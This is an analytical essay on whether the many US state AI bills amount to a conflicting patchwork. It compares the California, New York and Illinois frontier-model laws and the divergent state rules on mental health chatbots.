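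In their data, the states with the most bills also did not necessarily pass the most laws. States that Trump won in 2024 had 42% of the active bills but 62% of the signed laws. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa saw the same pattern in the five most common topics, where New York considered 76 bills and passed few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter.

More bills don't reliably lead to more laws. By March 2026, MultiState had counted more AI bills for the year than in all of 2025. But Brennen found that states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, 12 fewer than by the same date a year earlier, partly because Texas, which passed many AI laws in 2025, had no regular session in 2026.

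### Do failed bills cost companies anything?

A company may have to pay someone to read a bill, work out its requirements and perhaps lobby against it long before anyone knows whether it will pass. S&P Global's *Little tech braces for impact of state AI law patchwork* (2025) reported that smaller technology companies were worried about proposed rules as well as adopted ones.

There is indirect evidence that following AI bills costs companies money. MultiState's clients pay it to follow legislation. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* attributed the small share of AI bills that pass partly to "pushback from industry", which takes staff time and lobbyists' fees. But there seems to be no published estimate of what a company spends on following AI bills. The cost is also unlikely to rise in proportion to the headline number, since most of the bills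 set no duties for companies. FPF's 295 bills would be a better starting point for an estimate than 1,000, and any one company would need to follow only some of those.

AI developers have reason to keep track of failed proposals, because they sometimes come back. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models, in 2024. Its sponsor introduced SB 53 the next year, and it became law. Illinois legislators considered a frontier-model bill in 2025 without enacting it, then passed one in 2026 that requires yearly outside audits.

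The growth in chatbot laws is weaker evidence, although the numbers are larger. Two states enacted companion chatbot laws in 2025, and 14 enacted such laws or similar ones in the first half of 2026. But Brennen found that most of the new laws built on the two that California and New York had already passed, so a company could have anticipated them by following enacted laws.

Algorithmic discrimination bills failed everywhere in 2025 and nearly disappeared in 2026, when Colorado also scaled back the law that had inspired them. Companies that had followed those bills closely were preparing for rules that never took effect, though their own lobbying may be one reason why.

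## Does a large number of bills show that companies face conflicting rules?

A large number of bills does not by itself show that companies face conflicting rules. If fifty states passed the same law, the count would rise by fifty, but there would be almost no conflict. Even two laws can conflict if no company can obey both at once. The 1,000 bills that states introduced would create a patchwork only if enough of them passed, applied to the same companies, and imposed duties that differed in ways that made them costly or impossible to meet together.

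The results for 2025 weaken the first two assumptions. By 21 November, 12% of the year's bills had become law, and only 26 of the new laws placed mandates on private companies. Most of those 26 covered a single industry or use, so a Nevada utility and a California food delivery platform may each have just one new AI rule to follow, and a different one. But a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot in every state could come under many of the narrow laws. Whether it faces conflicting rules depends on how the duties differ.

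Some differences are harmless. If one state wants a report within 15 days and another within three, a company that reports within three days satisfies both. Filing the same information in several places costs money but doesn't force a company to choose which law to follow. Differences are serious when one state requires what another forbids, or when a product is legal in one state and illegal in another.

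### The case for a patchwork

Frazier and Thierer argued that state bills differ in how they define "artificial intelligence" and in who counts as a developer, deployer or distributor. Many of the bills also rely on open-ended terms such as "reasonable care" and "high-risk", which trial courts would have to interpret, so two states could pass identical wording and end up with different rules. In their most concrete example, they wrote that if a handful of states passed their own versions of New York's RAISE Act, AI laboratories would need different auditors in different states, each using different metrics.

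Sam Altman's Senate testimony is weaker evidence of conflicting rules than its frequent use suggests. Senator Cynthia Lummis asked AI developers how a patchwork of state laws would affect them if "significantly burdensome" mandates proliferated. Altman answered this hypothetical question by saying that a patchwork would be "quite bad" and would slow OpenAI down. He named no conflicting laws in the exchange that Frazier and Thierer quote.

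Governor Jared Polis was dealing with an actual law, Colorado's, and expected a patchwork of such laws to deter both innovation and competition. The worry about competition mostly concerns small firms, which have fewer customers across whom to spread legal costs. Frazier and Thierer extended it to open-source AI developers, who typically lack the resources to deal with complicated rules. They also pointed out that cities, led by New York City, were writing their own AI rules, which a count of state bills leaves out.

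They also argue that a single Californian law, such as the vetoed SB 1047, could in effect dictate how companies develop AI across the country, because many of the leading models come from California. That would make the number of state bills almost irrelevant. The argument supports letting Congress decide instead of California, but it gives little reason to fear a patchwork, since developers would all be following the same rule.

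### The case against

Steven Adler, who had estimated how few of the bills mattered to frontier developers, asked people who warn of a patchwork to name contradictions between state laws. This is a fair request, and the debate would be better if more people had tried to answer it. But it is a strict test, since laws can be expensive to follow together without contradicting each other.

In an April 2026 review for the Institute for Family Studies, Jared Hayden argued that the states largely agree. He sorted 276 laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 by subject, placing some in more than one group. He found 82 laws on deepfakes in 38 states, 69 consumer protection laws in 28 states and 46 education laws in 30 states. He concluded that Americans broadly want the same things from AI law, including transparency, safety and human control over important decisions. On this reading, the 33 laws with rules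 specific to developers or deployers, which came from only 12 states, hardly amount to a dangerous patchwork.

The review is good evidence that states worry about the same things, but legislators who share a worry can still write incompatible rules. Hayden did not compare the duties law by law, and conceded that the laws do not all use the same definitions and language. Hayden also noted in a footnote that bills define "high risk" differently, which is very close to Frazier and Thierer's complaint.

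The review also misdescribes two laws that matter to this argument. It presents Nevada's AB 406 as a rule about school counsellors and leaves Nevada off its list of states that regulate mental health chatbots, although the law reaches well beyond schools. This makes the states look more alike than they are. The error may come from the bill's early framing, as Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* reports that legislators first presented it as a narrow ban on AI counselling in public schools. The review's outdated account of the RAISE Act makes the states look less alike than they are, because it includes a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which New York had dropped the month before.

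### Copied bills

Legislators often copy bills from each other or from templates that outside groups write. Copying inflates the number of bills, but it also makes the resulting laws more alike, so a high count can be a sign of agreement.

For example, a working group of lawmakers from more than 45 states coordinated the leading algorithmic discrimination bills to try to create a uniform law, according to Frazier and Thierer. Each state that took up the idea added at least one bill to the national total. If the bills had all passed, companies would have faced similar duties in each state, though probably not identical ones, because legislators edit what they copy. None passed in 2025, so they raised that year's count without creating either common or conflicting rules.

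It is hard to say how many of the bills in the total are copies. Pham and colleagues compared 1,804 state and federal bills with three templates: one that the human resources software company Workday reportedly developed, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). They split each text into sentences, ignored those shorter than ten words, and scored the similarity of bill and template sentences by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. They classed a bill as highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences scored 80% or more against it.

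They found 25 matches: 12 with the Lawyers' Committee template, nine with Workday's and four with ALEC's. Even if each match was a different bill, that is only 1.4% of the bills. But the test covers only three templates and doesn't compare the state bills with one another or with Colorado's law, so it can't show that copying is rare. The ten-sentence threshold also misses looser borrowing. Reporters at The Record linked Connecticut's SB 2 to the Workday template in 2024, but the bill didn't meet the threshold.

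Copying also doesn't always lead states to a single standard. In Illinois, New York and Washington, legislators filed some bills that closely resembled the Lawyers' Committee template and others that closely resembled Workday's. If states enact different templates, companies could face two or three sets of rules, which would be easier to manage than fifty but still not uniform.

### Three laws on frontier models

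Laws on frontier models offer the best test of the argument about auditors, because three states have now passed one. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, came first. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July.

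The amendment brought New York much closer to California. The original RAISE Act applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and costing over $100 million to train. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version adopts California's definition of covered models and replaces much of the rest with California's text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* now repeat long passages of SB 53 almost word for word. For example, all three define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

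| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
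| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | Every year, plus a share of the regulator's costs |

A developer can satisfy all three laws by following the strictest rule on each point. It can report every incident within 72 hours and publish one framework, since the three laws list the same ten topics for it to cover. It can also hire an auditor, which Illinois requires and neither of the other laws forbids.

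A developer must still make some filings more than once. An incident may require separate reports to three states, and New York and Illinois each require their own registration and payment. Both states let a developer use a federal reporting standard instead of their own if state officials have approved it, but neither law allows this for another state's standard. These requirements add costs, though small ones for a company with revenue above $500 million.

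The definitions do vary a little, as Frazier and Thierer expected. California and New York define an "artificial intelligence model" in identical words, while Illinois takes its definition of AI from a state law on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. The difference is unlikely to matter much, because all three laws set the same computing threshold for what counts as a frontier model.

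Frazier and Thierer's prediction about auditors has not come true so far. MultiState notes that the final RAISE Act leaves out the third-party audits in earlier drafts, so Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires them. Under the Illinois law, an auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, but doesn't have to come from Illinois. If a second state required audits, it could accept the same auditor, or it could set different criteria and create the problem that Frazier and Thierer described.

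Lawyers have described the three laws in opposite ways. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the Illinois law adds to "an emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are defensible, since the core duties match but Illinois has added an expensive one. The first fits better because a large developer can reasonably comply with all three laws.

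The companies' behaviour supports the same conclusion. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, even though it went further than the laws in California and New York. They may have had strategic reasons, and they can afford the audits. The argument about small firms is weak here because developers with revenue of $500 million or less are exempt from the framework and audit requirements, although any that train a frontier model must still publish basic information and report incidents.

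The actual cost of following all three laws is still unknown. The New York law and the first parts of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has yet had to comply with all three at once.

### Three laws on mental health chatbots

The rules for mental health chatbots differ much more. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB 1806) is meant to protect people from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". It reserves therapy for licensed professionals, who may use AI for tasks such as transcribing sessions if the client consents. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own.

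Nevada's AB 406 bans the product more directly. It prohibits companies from offering AI systems designed to provide professional mental or behavioural healthcare, or claiming that an AI system can provide it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). It also limits how licensed professionals can use AI.

Utah's HB 452 lets companies offer mental health chatbots if the chatbots disclose that they are not human and clearly label any advertisements, and if the companies do not sell or share data that identifies individual users. The Institute for Family Studies says the law also gives companies a legal defence if they meet its governance requirements.

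A company can obey all three laws, but only by not offering an AI therapist in Illinois or Nevada. Utah doesn't require anyone to sell one, so there is no strict contradiction. But while a frontier developer can follow the strictest rule by filing reports sooner and paying for an audit, a company built on an AI therapist would have to give up the product nationwide, or sell it in Utah and block users in the other two states.

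A mental health chatbot that meets every condition in Utah can be illegal in Illinois, which is the best answer the two sets of laws provide to Adler's request. The Institute for Family Studies lists both states' laws as examples of regulating these chatbots, and they do respond to the same concern, but the difference between them matters more to a company that wants to sell such a chatbot.

Definitions also matter more for the bans. A company that makes a meditation or companionship app has to work out whether the app counts as therapy under Illinois law and as designed to provide professional care under Nevada law. The answers could differ, and a small company would have to pay for legal advice or stay out of those states. The bans also have no exemption for small firms comparable to the $500 million threshold in the frontier laws.

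Some objections to these bans would apply even if every state had the same law. The Reason Foundation argues that Nevada's law could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. If that is right, a uniform national ban would be worse, since it would deny the treatment to everyone. When state laws differ, people in Utah can at least try these products, and other states can see what happens.

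### Ball's forecast for 2026

In 2025 Dean Ball thought most state AI bills were harmless. By mid-January 2026 he was much more worried. He wrote in *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (Hyperdimensional, 2026) that there were now too many substantive bills for one person to cover properly. The bills dealt with subjects such as liability, pricing, child safety, companion chatbots and occupational licensing, and states were taking several different approaches to each.

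Ball described three ways state law tends to develop. States sometimes converge on nearly identical laws, or they settle on a handful of frameworks, the strictest of which generally becomes the national standard, as has happened with data privacy. Occasionally they produce a true patchwork of regimes that don't fit into neat groups. Ball thought it too early to be sure, but wrote that a patchwork was "not only possible, but perhaps even likely".

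Bills with the same label differed. One "transparency" bill in New York would have required developers to list the web address of every source of their training data, while another in Missouri would have required anyone who shared an AI-modified image to disclose that AI had modified it. On companion chatbots, a Florida bill would have required hourly reminders that the chatbot is not human, while a Tennessee bill would have made it a serious felony to train a model to act as a companion. Enacting both chatbot bills would have created the same kind of split as the mental health laws.

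But these were bills, though Ball, who has long favoured broad federal preemption, sometimes called them "laws". The essay is a better argument than a raw count because it addresses what the bills would require, but the argument still assumes that enough of them will pass.

The laws states had enacted by mid-2026 fit Ball's second outcome better than his third, at least on the subjects with the clearest evidence. New York moved closer to California's approach on frontier models, and Illinois then built on both. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois), so developers have a strong reason to follow the strictest version nationwide. Most of the year's new companion chatbot laws also built on those of California and New York. The algorithmic discrimination bills that Ball had seen returning in three states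 led to little new law.

New York's convergence came only after the governor and legislators negotiated a rewrite of a bill that had already passed. The mental health laws show that states can also adopt incompatible frameworks. Ball's forecast could still prove right on algorithmic pricing. Ball expected at least some of the pricing bills to pass, and they ranged from measures with basic exemptions to ones that might stop a delivery company from using a customer's address to set the delivery price.
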